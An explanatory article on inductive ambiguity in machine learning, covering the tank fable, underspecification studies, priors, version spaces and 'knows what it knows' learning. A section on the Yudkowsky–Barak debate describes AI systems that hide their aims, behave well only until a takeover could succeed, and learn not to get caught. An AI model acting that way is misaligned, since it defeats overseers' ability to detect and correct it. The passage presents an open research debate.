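# Recognising uncertainty about unusual cases as a requirement for reliable learning

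## What makes an unusual case hard for a learner?

In machine learning, a learner is a program that derives a rule from examples instead of receiving it from a programmer. Some inputs it receives in use will be unusual, meaning rare in the examples or absent from them. Reliability could mean that the learner answers such inputs correctly on the first attempt or, more modestly, that it recognises when its examples don't determine the answer and reports its uncertainty.

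The usual illustration is a fable, told in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* (2015), about researchers who trained a neural network, a program that learns by adjusting numerical weights, to spot enemy tanks hiding in a forest. Every photograph with a tank was taken on a sunny day and every photograph of the empty forest on a cloudy one, so the network learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. In a version Yudkowsky told in 2008, with the weather reversed, the researchers held back half of their 200 photographs as a test, and the network classified all 100 correctly. On the Pentagon's own photographs, it did no better than chance. The test could not expose the mistake because the held-back photographs had the same link between tanks and weather.

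The tank story is probably untrue. Gwern Branwen, who collected versions of it in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, found tellings back to 1992 that contradict one another. In some the network separates tanks from forest, in others American tanks from Russian ones, and it relies on the weather, the angle of the shadows or the way someone developed the film. He traces the story to a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s. Fredkin supports this in an email quoted in *machine learning and unintended consequences*, where he recalls pointing out after a talk in Los Angeles that one picture was sunny and the other cloudy. A similar popular story, about a classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow, is no better as evidence, since its makers trained it badly on purpose to see whether people would notice. Classifiers do seem to make this kind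 of mistake, though. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues relay a case from the laboratory of the machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich, where staff had prepared microscope slides of different bugs on different days. A classifier sorted the bugs with remarkable accuracy by the size of the bubbles in the slides.

Jessica Taylor gave an example in a 2016 talk, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, published as *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*. A classifier learns to recognise cats from pictures of house cats and dogs, then has to classify a wild cat. A person knows from experience that wild cats are cats, but the training pictures don't necessarily imply it.

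### Rules that fit the same examples

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) sets out the standard vocabulary for such problems. The learner receives inputs x₁, …, x_N with their answers y₁, …, y_N. A hypothesis h is one candidate rule for mapping inputs to answers, and the hypothesis class is the set of rules the learner considers. The designer wants a hypothesis with low risk, R(h) = E[ℓ(h(x), y)], where the loss ℓ measures how bad an answer is and E is the average over everything the learner might meet. The learner cannot compute that average, so it looks for a hypothesis with a low average loss on its own examples, (1/N) Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ).

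For the tank photographs, "contains a tank" and "is bright" both fit the training data with zero error. This is an example of underspecification, in which several hypotheses fit the training data equally well but differ on new cases. The learner chooses between them through its inductive bias, the assumptions built into the hypothesis class and the training method that let it generalise to new inputs. The network learns brightness because it is by far the simpler pattern. A learner needs some inductive bias to conclude anything about inputs it has not seen, but here the bias favours brightness when the network's makers wanted it to recognise tanks, and the training data cannot reveal the mismatch.

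The link between tanks and sunshine does no harm as long as tanks keep appearing in sunshine. It starts to matter after a distribution shift, which is a difference between the cases a learner was trained on and the cases it is used on.

### Three kinds of unusual case

Some unusual cases appear in training, but only rarely. Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning of Robust Models*, discuss a well-studied example, telling waterbirds from land birds. Most photographs show waterbirds against water and land birds against land, with a few exceptions. A classifier that relies on the background will do well on a test set with the same mix but badly wherever the exceptions are common. The exceptions show that the background is a poor guide, but the learner loses very little by ignoring them. If someone marks the exceptions, the problem is easy to fix by training on equal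 numbers of exceptions and typical photographs, so that the background no longer predicts the bird.

Other cases are new, but their answers follow from the learner's data and assumptions. In an example from Hüllermeier and Waegeman, the inputs are points on a page, and the learner assumes that the positive points are exactly those inside some rectangle with sides parallel to the page's edges. Every rectangle that fits the data must contain the smallest such rectangle around the positive examples, so a new point inside that smallest rectangle is certainly positive, even if no example lies near it. A new point is certainly negative if every such rectangle that contains both it and all the positive examples also contains a known negative example.

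That leaves inputs that are both new and open. In the rectangle problem, these are points that some fitting rectangles include and others leave out. The wild cat and a tank on a cloudy day are also new and open inputs.

Whether a case is hard depends on the learner as much as on the input. In Hüllermeier and Waegeman's example, if the learner makes a weaker assumption and also allows tilted rectangles in its hypothesis class, none of the query points has a certain answer any longer, even though the data are the same. Wider experience has the opposite effect, so a wild cat would not be unusual for a model that had already learned from millions of captioned animal pictures. Sample size matters too, because a case that is rare in the world may be missing from a training set. If one photograph in 10,000 shows the telling combination, about nine in ten training sets of 1,000 photographs will contain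 no example of it.

### Ignorance and chance

A learner can be uncertain about a case for more than one reason. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare asking whether a coin will land heads or tails with asking whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". Someone who knows no Swahili might give even odds both times. The uncertainty about the coin is called aleatoric because it comes from chance in the outcome, and no further information removes it. A dictionary would resolve the uncertainty about the word, which is epistemic because it comes from not knowing which hypothesis is right.

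A single probability does not show whether an outcome is inherently unpredictable or the learner lacks knowledge. A coin known to be fair has a one-half probability of landing heads, and so does a coin of unknown bias, averaged over all the possible biases. Similarly, if a tank classifier reports 50 per cent for a tank on a cloudy day, such pictures might be inherently a toss-up, or the classifier might have learned two rules that give opposite answers. Asking someone would help only if the rules disagree.

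Textbooks often define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. Young (2026) qualifies this definition in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proving that more data from the same source can leave such uncertainty unchanged. In the proof, inputs are either 0 or 1. All training data come from 0, where the labels are fair coin flips. At 1, the label equals a hidden bit J, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A learner predicting the label at 1 has exactly one bit of uncertainty, however many more examples it sees from 0, because those examples carry no information about J. A single labelled example from 1 removes the uncertainty entirely. Similarly, in the tank story, a million more photographs from the same sunny and cloudy days would still fit "tank" and "bright" equally well, while one picture of an empty forest in sunshine would distinguish them. Young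 concludes that "collect more data" and "collect different data" are separate recommendations, and that a single uncertainty score does not show which one applies.

Researchers argue about how far the distinction can carry. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024)

 makes the case that the field has loaded too many separate ideas onto two words, and that different researchers use them differently. A position paper on language-model agents, *Position* (2025), cites experiments in which scores designed to measure chance were about as good at flagging unfamiliar inputs as scores designed to measure ignorance. Hüllermeier and Waegeman themselves treat the line as movable: two classes that overlap when the learner sees one feature may separate cleanly once it sees a second. For unusual cases a coarse version is enough, namely whether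 a label from the right place would settle the answer.

### Answering correctly or noticing the doubt

Taylor and colleagues describe two ways of coping with inputs that differ from the training data. A designer can make statistical assumptions realistic enough for the learner to generalise correctly, or the learner can detect that the situation is new and do something cautious, such as asking a human. Declining to answer or act in this way is called abstention.

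To label the cloudy-day tank correctly on the first attempt, the learner needs a bias that happens to match what its makers meant. To abstain, it does not need to know what they meant, but it does need some way to represent that they could have meant either of two things. It seems fair to expect the right answer for a rare case that the training data cover, or for a new case whose answer follows from them, and a learner that kept asking about those cases would be a nuisance. It is harder to say whether anyone can fairly expect the right answer when the data leave it open.

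Average accuracy barely distinguishes a learner that gets unusual cases wrong from one that recognises its uncertainty about them. Suppose one bird photograph in 1,000 shows a waterbird on land. A learner that goes by the background gets the other 999 right and this one wrong. A second learner gets the same 999 right and answers "I don't know" to this one. Both have answered 99.9 per cent correctly. But if a wrong answer does 10,000 times as much harm as having to ask a human, the first learner has done 10,000 times as much harm as the second.

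Most guarantees in statistical learning theory concern averages of this kind. In *Reliable prediction*, Taylor (writing as jessicat, 2016) objected that these guarantees are too weak where the test data do not always resemble the training data and one mistaken prediction can cause a catastrophe. Methods that report their own uncertainty can have the same weakness. Conformal prediction gives a set of plausible answers that contains the true one, say, 95 per cent of the time, but the misses can still fall mostly on unusual inputs. Taylor and colleagues reject it for settings where a single error could be very harmful. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make a related point about medicine, where a patient wants to know how reliable a test is in her own case and its reliability over all patients may be of little use to her.

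Bayesians reply, according to Hüllermeier and Waegeman, that a learner that always has to answer should give the answer with the best expected result, and that the source of its uncertainty may make no difference. That seems right for such a learner. Distinguishing between sources of uncertainty is useful when the learner can refuse to answer, wait or gather information, and designers can often give it those options.

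### Inductive ambiguity as a research problem

In AI safety, the question grew out of attempts to teach machines human values by example. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, imagined a training set that labels happy humans "good" and needlessly suffering humans "bad". The simplest generalisation might be that people value human-shaped things that mimic happiness, and a system that learned this could start building animatronic dolls. They posed "ambiguity identification" as the technical problem of using the training data and a model of the world to find the dimensions that the data do not cover, and asking the operators about them.

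Yudkowsky named the general problem "inductive ambiguity" on a page dated April 2015. In a March 2016 note on reliable prediction, Taylor required that a predictor either be reliable or indicate when it might not be. Later that year, the MIRI agenda by Taylor and colleagues listed "inductive ambiguity identification" first among eight research topics. Its standard was a system that makes no significant mistakes after some period, and it cited as a precedent the "knows what it knows" (KWIK) framework, in which a learner may decline to answer.

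In active learning, an established field of computer science, the learner chooses which inputs a human should label. Yudkowsky doubted that it addressed the same problem, and the tank classifier shows why. Brightness is simple, so the network learns it first. To refine this concept, the learner asks about inputs near its boundary, so it shows the user random fields of pixels at middling brightness. The user answers "not a tank" each time, and the learner concludes that a tank picture must be very bright. These questions locate the boundary of the brightness concept precisely, but none of them could have revealed that it was the wrong concept. To find the error, the learner needed to notice that the examples also fit the concept "tank" and ask about a picture of a tank under cloud.

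Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues reproduced the failure in a small simulation. Each input has two coordinates. One determines the label, and the other tends to agree with it, so most of the data lie along a diagonal. The learned boundary is tilted as a result. The learner counts points as uncertain when they lie close to that boundary, so it asks for the labels of points it mostly classifies correctly already. It overlooks a large region further away, where its answers are wrong but it doesn't count them as uncertain. Points that break the correlation still get higher uncertainty scores on average, even if many individual ones do not, so the researchers average the scores over whole sources of data, such as the region where a photograph was taken.

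Active learning can also work as intended if the learner has both concepts, tank type and brightness, from the start. In the version of the fable that Taylor and colleagues use, the Soviet tanks were photographed in sunshine and the American ones under cloud. A learner that keeps every plausible hypothesis would select a picture of an American tank on a sunny day for labelling, and that one label would rule out brightness as the concept. The difficulty is getting the learner to include the second concept among its hypotheses. Yudkowsky suggested blocking the concept already learned, training again, and seeing whether a substantially different one emerges.

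A learner that finds rival concepts too easily has the opposite problem. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes a system that asks about wind patterns in its first week and elevation differences in its second, and asks whether people need brains only long after the programmers have lost interest. Humans find it obvious which of these ambiguities matters. Paul Christiano, commenting on Yudkowsky's Arbital page, thought a moderately sophisticated reasoner could also work this out by predicting what a human would say about the competing classifications. For him, the real question was whether it would be motivated to ask. A reply in the same thread pointed out that a system still using induction to learn what a user is, or wants, cannot assume that knowledge each time it makes a basic induction.

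## Can a learner be expected to get unusual cases right on the first attempt?

In general it can't, as an example from the AI safety researcher Benjamin Plaut shows. A robot learns to make coffee in kitchens where the worktop holds only mugs and ingredients. When it is later put to use, it finds a vase in its way. Breaking the vase is probably bad, but nothing in the robot's training rules out that it would be good or make no difference.

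### What the argument rules out

Suppose two hypotheses, h₁ and h₂, both fit every example in the training data D but give different answers to a new input x, and either could be the rule the designer has in mind. The learner's answer depends on D, its inductive bias and perhaps some random numbers, none of which changes with the designer's unstated intention. Without random numbers, the learner therefore gives the same answer whichever rule the designer meant, so it is wrong for at least one of them. Choosing at random can't guarantee a right answer either. If k such hypotheses give k different answers, the learner's chances of giving each answer add up to at most 1, so at least one of those answers has a chance of at most 1/k.

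This rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't limit how often a guess will succeed, which depends on how often each hypothesis is the intended one. If 999 owners in 1,000 want their vases whole, a robot that always reaches around the vase will be right 99.9 per cent of the time, even though its coffee training gave it no reason to do so. Reaching around is also acceptable if the vase doesn't matter, so the robot can act well without knowing whether it does.

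The designer could add vases to the training kitchens, which would resolve the ambiguity for vases. But no training set covers every object that might appear on a worktop, and some situations do not exist yet when training ends. The same ambiguity can affect a whole goal. In the video game CoinRun, the coin was always at the right-hand wall during training, so training did not establish whether the agents should reach the coin or the wall. A more serious objection is that the learner usually has other information besides D.

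### Equal test scores, different rules

The argument matters in practice because ordinary training does not reliably settle on the intended hypothesis, even when that hypothesis fits the data. Two studies from 2019 and 2020 showed this.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies started from the same model and used the same examples. They differed only in the order of the examples and the initial weights of a small classifier on top. On ordinary sentence pairs held back from training, every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent, and any two copies agreed on 93.1 per cent of the answers on average.

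The researchers then used sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words, but "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". Guessing would score 50 per cent on these pairs.

| Sentence pairs | Example of a false implication | Lowest copy | Highest copy | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
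| Ordinary | (various) | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
| Subject and object swapped | The doctor visited the lawyer → The lawyer visited the doctor | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Prepositional phrase | The tourist by the manager saw the artists → The artists saw the manager | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clause | The actors saw the author who the judge advised → The author saw the judge | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| Conjunction | The doctors saw the athlete and the judge → The athlete saw the judge | 12% | 72% | 45% |
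| Passive | The student was stopped by the doctor → The student stopped the doctor | 0% | 4% | 1% |

Chance events in training determined how well a copy did on most of these sentences, but all 100 copies got nearly all the passives wrong. A learner's bias can consistently favour the wrong rule, so agreement between copies doesn't prove that they are right.

The copies also seem to have learned different rules, rather than the same rule with varying success. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites a later finding that copies that used syntax and copies that mostly matched words lie in separate basins of the loss landscape. A basin is a region of weight settings around a low point of the training loss, and training by small improvements tends to stay within it.

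Choosing the copy with the best ordinary score would be a poor way to find the one that learned syntax, since such small differences can be mostly noise. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 training runs of BERT's smaller version on another sentence task. The top 15 per cent of runs on one set of ordinary examples did only 0.09 per cent better than average on a second set. For the larger version, whose training is less stable, the differences between runs were mostly real.

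D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found the same pattern in images, medical records and genetics. They distinguish underspecification, where the intended rule scores as well as the shortcut on the training data, from a more familiar failure where the shortcut scores better. For example, doctors had inked around skin lesions they judged cancerous, so a classifier scored higher if it relied on the ink.

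Their simplest example is a model of an epidemic in a population of N people, of whom S can still catch the disease and I have it. If β is the rate of transmission and D is now the number of days a person stays infectious, infections change at the rate

dI/dt = β(S/N)I − I/D.

Early in an epidemic, almost everyone can still catch the disease, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early data are enough to estimate this difference but not β or D separately. A transmission rate of 0.4 per day with ten infectious days gives a growth rate of 0.3, and so does a rate of 1.3 with a single infectious day. At the peak, about 40 per cent of the population is infected with the first pair of values and about 3 per cent with the second. D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to simulated early data and got peaks that differed by orders of magnitude, depending on the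 value of D they started from.

They also trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. Average accuracy was 75.9 per cent on standard test photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7 per cent on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Two copies disagreed on about 25 per cent of standard photographs of certain household objects, and on 51 per cent when the same kinds of object appeared in unusual positions and settings. Ten copies of a classifier for diabetic eye disease had similar error rates on the cameras used in training, but their error rates varied more on a new camera. Changing only the seed is likely to miss some rival hypotheses, and deliberately training networks to disagree can uncover more.

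D'Amour and colleagues repeated the image test with a larger classifier first trained on 300 million other pictures. Its accuracy on pixelated photographs rose to 55.5 per cent, and disagreement between copies of it on the unusually placed objects fell from 51 to 25 per cent. The broader training helped, but the copies still disagreed more than twice as often on the unusual photographs as on the standard ones.

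### What earlier experience can settle

The case for expecting right answers begins with that improvement. Modern learners rarely start from nothing, and Bayes' rule shows how earlier experience can help where the training data cannot:

P(h₁ | D) / P(h₂ | D) = [P(D | h₁) / P(D | h₂)] × [P(h₁) / P(h₂)].

The left side is the odds between two hypotheses after seeing the data D. If both hypotheses fit the data equally well, the first factor on the right is 1 and the odds stay the same as before, which need not have been even. A language model has read many passages in which someone breaks a vase and someone else is upset, so it could start in the kitchen with odds of thousands to one in favour of keeping the vase whole. On this view, the coffee robot's problem is that its makers taught it only about coffee.

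People learn in much the same way. McCoy and colleagues note that children who hear very different sentences end up with similar grammars, which suggests that a strong shared bias can lead them to a grammar that the data alone would not determine. A bias that nearly always leads learners to the intended rule is enough for most purposes, even if no one can prove that it always will.

Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (2022), tested how well people and language models work out which rule someone means. The learner sees sentences labelled X or Y and has to label a new one. Each sentence has two features that could determine the label. For example, "The duck is in the canyon" mentions an animal and an outdoor place. The study used six such features, arranged in three pairs.

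In one experiment, each participant or model saw one example of each label, so either of two features could have determined the label. When the instruction didn't name the relevant feature, people generally scored about 50 per cent, as did the models that understood the format. When it did, people were perfect on all but one of the six tasks, and the best models came close. Even without being told the feature, people got every answer right when it was the word "not", perhaps because they find negation especially noticeable. If the experimenters had instead meant the other feature in the pair, favouring negation would have led people to the wrong answer whenever the two features conflicted.

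Another experiment showed up to 20 examples, one at a time, and gave the correct answer after each. The researchers compared the results with a Bayesian oracle, an ideal learner that guesses until the examples identify the feature and makes no mistakes after that. The best model, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, did better than the human participants. This comparison is a little unfair to the humans, who were paid online workers and may have tired over 20 examples. Every model did much worse than the oracle.

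Practice with ambiguity helped a model that had no human-feedback training. The researchers trained it on 272 prompts from four of the tasks, each of which became clear only as the examples accumulated, and it then matched or beat the best human-feedback model on the remaining two tasks. Training on prompts in which only one feature varied, and which were therefore never ambiguous, brought no improvement.

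These results show that models can learn to use disambiguating evidence quickly once they receive it. Until then, even the oracle can only guess, because the experimenters picked the feature at random and no prior could help. Newer models face the same limit. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) compares examples that identify the task with examples that leave it ambiguous, using the same test questions. Two Qwen language models, one much larger than the other, were more accurate with the identifying examples, and this advantage over the ambiguous examples generally grew as the number of examples rose from two to eight.

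Real intentions are less arbitrary than the experimenters' choices, so prior experience should help more outside the laboratory. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, tested this with 60 requirements that a developer might have for a program that explains code, gives travel advice or describes products. They left some requirements out of the instructions and checked whether the model met them anyway. In 41.1 per cent of cases, it did so at least 98 per cent of the time. That figure was highest, at 70.7 per cent, for formatting requirements such as opening with a summary. It was 22.9 per cent for requirements that apply only under certain conditions, such as warning a traveller about the weather. These conditional requirements most resemble unusual cases, and the models' priors helped least with them.

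The guesses were also unstable. When a developer moved to a newer version of a model, performance was nearly twice as likely to fall by more than 20 per cent on an unstated requirement as on a stated one. The models in this study are now old, and stronger models guessed better, so today's models probably guess correctly more often. But a developer who relies on a correct guess cannot be sure that the next version will make the same one.

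A prior can also lead a model to draw a distinction nobody intended. An appendix to *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* describes a model that writes commands to create online storage for employees. The two examples it was given both had Japanese names and put the storage in Japan. For a new employee with a name like Margaret Richards, the model sometimes kept the Japanese region and sometimes chose another, and it switched far more often for white American names than for Indian or Greek ones. Adding one example with a name of the same origin as the new employee's nearly always fixed the problem. The model had learned to link names with places, which is often sensible, but nothing in the request showed whether the link applied here.

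In *AmbiK* (2025), a collection of instructions for kitchen robots, language-model methods generally did worse when an instruction was ambiguous, including when common-sense knowledge or safety should have settled its meaning.

It is hard to say how often open cases come up in practice, because researchers usually build tests out of them deliberately. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) uses 1,142 ambiguous questions with 3,649 possible readings, about three each, but the questions were not chosen as a representative sample of what people ask. *Ambig-DS* (2026), a similar test for data science agents, explicitly warns that its results show how agents fail under ambiguity, not how common it is.

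### New problems with settled answers

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that current systems can handle unfamiliar problems. It contains 50 research calculations from physics specialists, who had not published the answers. A typical one would take a world expert up to a day, and an expert in a neighbouring field considerably longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, working alone with web search and the ability to run code. Without web search, it and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each got 46. Several of Astra's answers looked wrong until the specialists found subtle mistakes in their own solutions.

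These problems were new, and Astra solved nearly all of them in a single run, which counts against the view that AI systems can only repeat their training data. The result doesn't refute the coffee-robot argument, though, because the problems had settled answers. One problem was to calculate a quantity called the Page time in a model of a four-dimensional black hole. A published paper solves a similar problem in five dimensions, and a solver has to adapt the equations and compute the result. The physics and the wording of the question determine the answer, even if nobody has worked it out before.

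Discovering the specialists' errors depended on this too. When Astra and a specialist disagreed, they could recheck the calculation to find out who was right, but there is no calculation they could check to find out whether the owner of the kitchen wanted the vase.

Weaker systems also made mistakes on the settled problems. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 applied the published five-dimensional formulas to the four-dimensional black hole without changing them, a mistake that came from lack of skill.

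In a few places the test came close to open questions. The only problem that every system failed, including Astra, gave them a curve and asked for a differential equation that would produce it. The setter had started from a particular equation, and the solution involved stretching some of the terms in the question, so success depended partly on guessing what the setter had in mind. Two other questions turned out not to specify all their conventions, so the physicists changed the marking to accept each convention the systems had used. An evaluator can change the marking afterwards, but a robot that chooses the wrong convention about vases may break one before anyone can correct it.

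High scores on new problems therefore do not show how a system will behave when the answer is open. But as skill improves, a larger share of the remaining errors should come from missing information about what somebody wanted, which makes the open cases stand out more.

### Rare cases and memory

The computer scientist Vitaly Feldman argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) that a learner often has to memorise individual examples to do well on rare cases. In his model, the data come from many subpopulations, many of them rare, such as unusual breeds in a collection of dog photographs. A learner may see only one example from a rare group, and it can't tell whether that example is a fluke or represents a group it will meet again. Enough of these groups do come up again that ignoring the single examples lowers the learner's overall accuracy.

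Suppose 1,000 rare groups each supply one case in 10,000, and together make up 10 per cent of all cases. In a training set of 10,000 examples, about 37 per cent of these groups will appear exactly once. A learner that memorises those single examples can hope to get the corresponding 3.7 per cent of future cases right. But another 37 per cent of the groups will not appear at all, so memorisation cannot help with the further 3.7 per cent of future cases that come from them.

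A learner may still do well on some unusual cases it has never seen, because groups of cases are usually related. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) notes that language models can predict rare contexts accurately through structure they share with common ones, such as synonyms. Similarly, a learner can probably recognise a dog of an unfamiliar breed. Feldman's argument supports requiring correct answers on rare cases that appear in the data, and shared structure extends that requirement to some cases that don't. Neither justifies the requirement when two rules fit the shared structure equally well and differ only on the new case.

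### Does safety depend on the first attempt?

The same question divides people who work on advanced AI. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that engineers can test an AI system only while it is too weak to kill them. Their methods must then work on one that can, and if the methods fail, nobody will be left to correct the mistake. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI, disagrees in *a non review of if anyone builds it everyone dies* (2025). He expects failures to grow continuously along with capabilities, giving people many chances to learn before a failure could be fatal.

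Yudkowsky replied that moving gradually from one situation to the other does not remove the need to generalise between them. Barak answered that there would be many small steps, and that methods that had worked on earlier problems would only have to work on the next one. Another commenter observed that Barak accepted the need to generalise but argued that people would be able to do it, which seems a fair description of the disagreement. A change of setting doesn't by itself show that generalisation will fail; as one participant pointed out, a machine built in America usually works in Australia.

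In this dispute, the developers are in the coffee robot's position, because they must draw a conclusion from limited data. A system might share their aims, or it might behave well only as long as it expects a takeover to fail. If both hypotheses predict good behaviour in every test the developers can run, more tests of the same sort will not show which is true, however gradually the systems improve.

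Barak answers that the two hypotheses make different predictions. He argues that current systems are not perfect at anything, so a system with hidden aims would sometimes reveal them, and with many copies from several companies in use, somebody would notice. His critics in the thread doubted that this would last. Systems might learn to hide their aims reliably long before they could take over, in which case the ones that developers catch and study would be unlike the ones that matter. Developers also tend to train away the bad behaviour they see, so the rate of observed failures would fall to zero whether the training had changed a system's aims or only taught it not to get caught.

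Barak wrote that if humanity fails, he expects it to have had many attempts and failed at all of them. He did not claim that things would go well by default.

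## How can disagreement between hypotheses tell a learner what it does not know?

When several rules fit the training data, a learner has no reliable way to pick the intended one, but it can check whether they agree on a given input. If they all give the same answer, the learner can give that answer without choosing between the rules. If they disagree, the learner can report that the training data don't determine the answer.

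### Answering where the rules agree

The exact version of this idea starts with a hypothesis class H. The version space V is the set of all hypotheses in H that agree with every labelled example so far. For each new input x, the learner takes these steps:

1. It computes h(x) for every hypothesis h in V.
2. If all the answers are the same, it gives that answer.
3. If they differ, it says "I don't know".
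4. If it then receives the correct label, it removes every hypothesis that got x wrong.

The inputs on which members of V differ make up the disagreement region, and the learner abstains on exactly those inputs.

This learner never gives a wrong answer if the true rule h\* belongs to H (realizability) and every label the learner receives equals h\*(x) (no noise). Since h\* then agrees with every labelled example, the learner never removes it from V. The learner answers only when all members of V agree on x, and h\* is one of them, so the answer is h\*(x).

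The proof does not depend on where x came from, so the guarantee covers each input separately, however unusual it is, whereas guarantees about average accuracy require new inputs to resemble the training data. The guarantee does depend on realizability, because if the version space lacks the true rule, its hypotheses can all agree on a wrong answer.

Suppose the inputs are whole numbers, and each hypothesis labels every number from some threshold upwards "yes" and every number below it "no". The learner has seen two examples, 30 labelled "no" and 50 labelled "yes". The threshold must then lie between 31 and 50, which leaves 20 hypotheses. The learner answers when all 20 agree, so it abstains only from 31 to 49. Distance from the training data is therefore a poor guide to which inputs the learner can label, since it can label 4,000, which is far from both examples, but not 31, which is next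 to one.

The number of abstentions depends heavily on the order of the inputs. Suppose the true threshold is 50 and the inputs arrive as 31, 32, 33 and so on. The learner abstains on 31, receives the label "no", and can remove only the hypothesis t = 31. The same thing happens for each input through 49, so the learner abstains 19 times. If 40 had come first, its label would have removed ten hypotheses at once. A learner that could choose its own inputs would need at most five labels.

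Another learner might never abstain and always answer with the majority of the version space. Whenever it is wrong, at least half of the remaining hypotheses were wrong too, and it removes them. Starting with 20, it has at most 10 left after one mistake, 5 after two, 2 after three and 1 after four, so it can make at most four mistakes, whatever order the examples come in. On the ascending sequence, the majority answer is correctly "no" through 48, and the last two hypotheses tie at 49, so it makes at most one mistake, where the cautious learner abstained 19 times. Which learner is better depends on how much harm a mistake does.

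### From reliable learning to perfect selective classification

Tom Mitchell introduced version spaces in 1977. Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, used them to guarantee that learning is both reliable and useful. They called a learning method reliable if the program it produces outputs "yes" only when the true answer is yes and "no" only when it is no. A method whose program always outputs "I don't know" meets that definition, so they also required the method to be useful, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ over the training examples, the program abstains on at most a fraction ε of inputs.

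Their example was the American tax authority's definition of a dependant, which combines family relationship, age, income, education and financial support. Such a definition is hard to learn all at once, so a teacher breaks it into simple parts, such as "is my child or my parent", and teaches one per lesson. For each part, the learner keeps every candidate formula that fits the examples. This is practical because each part combines only two simpler conditions with "and" or "or", so there are fairly few candidates. In later lessons, the learner uses only examples on which its candidates for each earlier part agree.

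The finished program might answer "I don't know" about a great-great-great-granddaughter who is under age and whose parents, grandparents and so on have all died. Rivest and Sloan thought it acceptable for the program not to classify such a rare case, as long as it did not misclassify it. Because the learner keeps a separate list for each part, it can identify which part is causing the doubt and ask the teacher for more help with it.

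El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, studied the general case, which they called perfect learning. A selective classifier consists of one function that gives answers and another that decides whether to answer. Its coverage is the proportion of inputs it answers. They proved that no classifier guaranteed never to err can have higher coverage than the version-space method. Suppose another classifier answered "yes" at 40 in the threshold example. The thresholds from 41 to 50 fit the data as well as the others do, and if one of them is the true one, that answer is wrong. A learner that must be certain, and has only these data and this hypothesis class, therefore has to abstain whenever the version-space method does.

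They also proved that for a finite class, after m random training examples and with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner abstains on at most a fraction

(1/m) × (|H| ln 2 + ln(1/δ))

of inputs from the same source, where |H| is the number of hypotheses. With 20 hypotheses and 1,000 examples, this comes to 1.7 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. With a million hypotheses, the learner would need about 69 million examples to bring the bound down to 1 per cent. A learner that always answers, using any one hypothesis that fits, needs only about 1,700 examples to guarantee an error rate of 1 per cent, because its bound grows with the logarithm of |H|. Certainty can be very expensive, and for some classes El-Yaniv and Wiener showed that no analysis could improve their bound by more than a constant factor.

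Infinite classes of hypotheses can be worse. El-Yaniv and Wiener considered a learner that separates two kinds of points on a page with a straight line, where the points lie on two arcs that bulge towards each other. However many points the learner has seen, some line fits them all but puts the next point on the opposite side from its neighbours on the arc, so the learner abstains on practically every new point. This arrangement is unusually bad, and if the points instead come from a few overlapping bell-shaped clouds, the share of abstentions shrinks towards zero as the examples accumulate.

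The learner can find out whether the infinitely many lines agree without listing them. It can add the new point to its data with the label "yes" and check whether a line still separates the two kinds, then do the same with "no". If a line exists in both cases, the lines disagree about the point and the learner abstains. Each check is a standard calculation that computers do quickly.

### The "knows what it knows" game

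Rivest and Sloan and El-Yaniv and Wiener measured usefulness on inputs that come from the same source as the training data. That is a strange assumption for a robot or any other agent whose own actions affect what it meets next. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, dropped it. Their KWIK framework is a game with these rules:

- The learner knows the hypothesis class H, an accuracy ε and a permitted failure probability δ.
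- An adversary picks the true rule h\* from H.
- In each round the adversary picks any input x. The learner gives either an answer ŷ or the output ⊥, which means "I don't know".
- An answer must be within ε of the true value y = h\*(x). A single answer outside that range makes the whole run a failure, and the probability of a failed run must be at most δ.
- After each ⊥ the learner observes the true value, or a noisy version of it.
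- The total number of ⊥s must stay below a bound B(ε, δ), however long the game lasts. Ideally B grows no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem.

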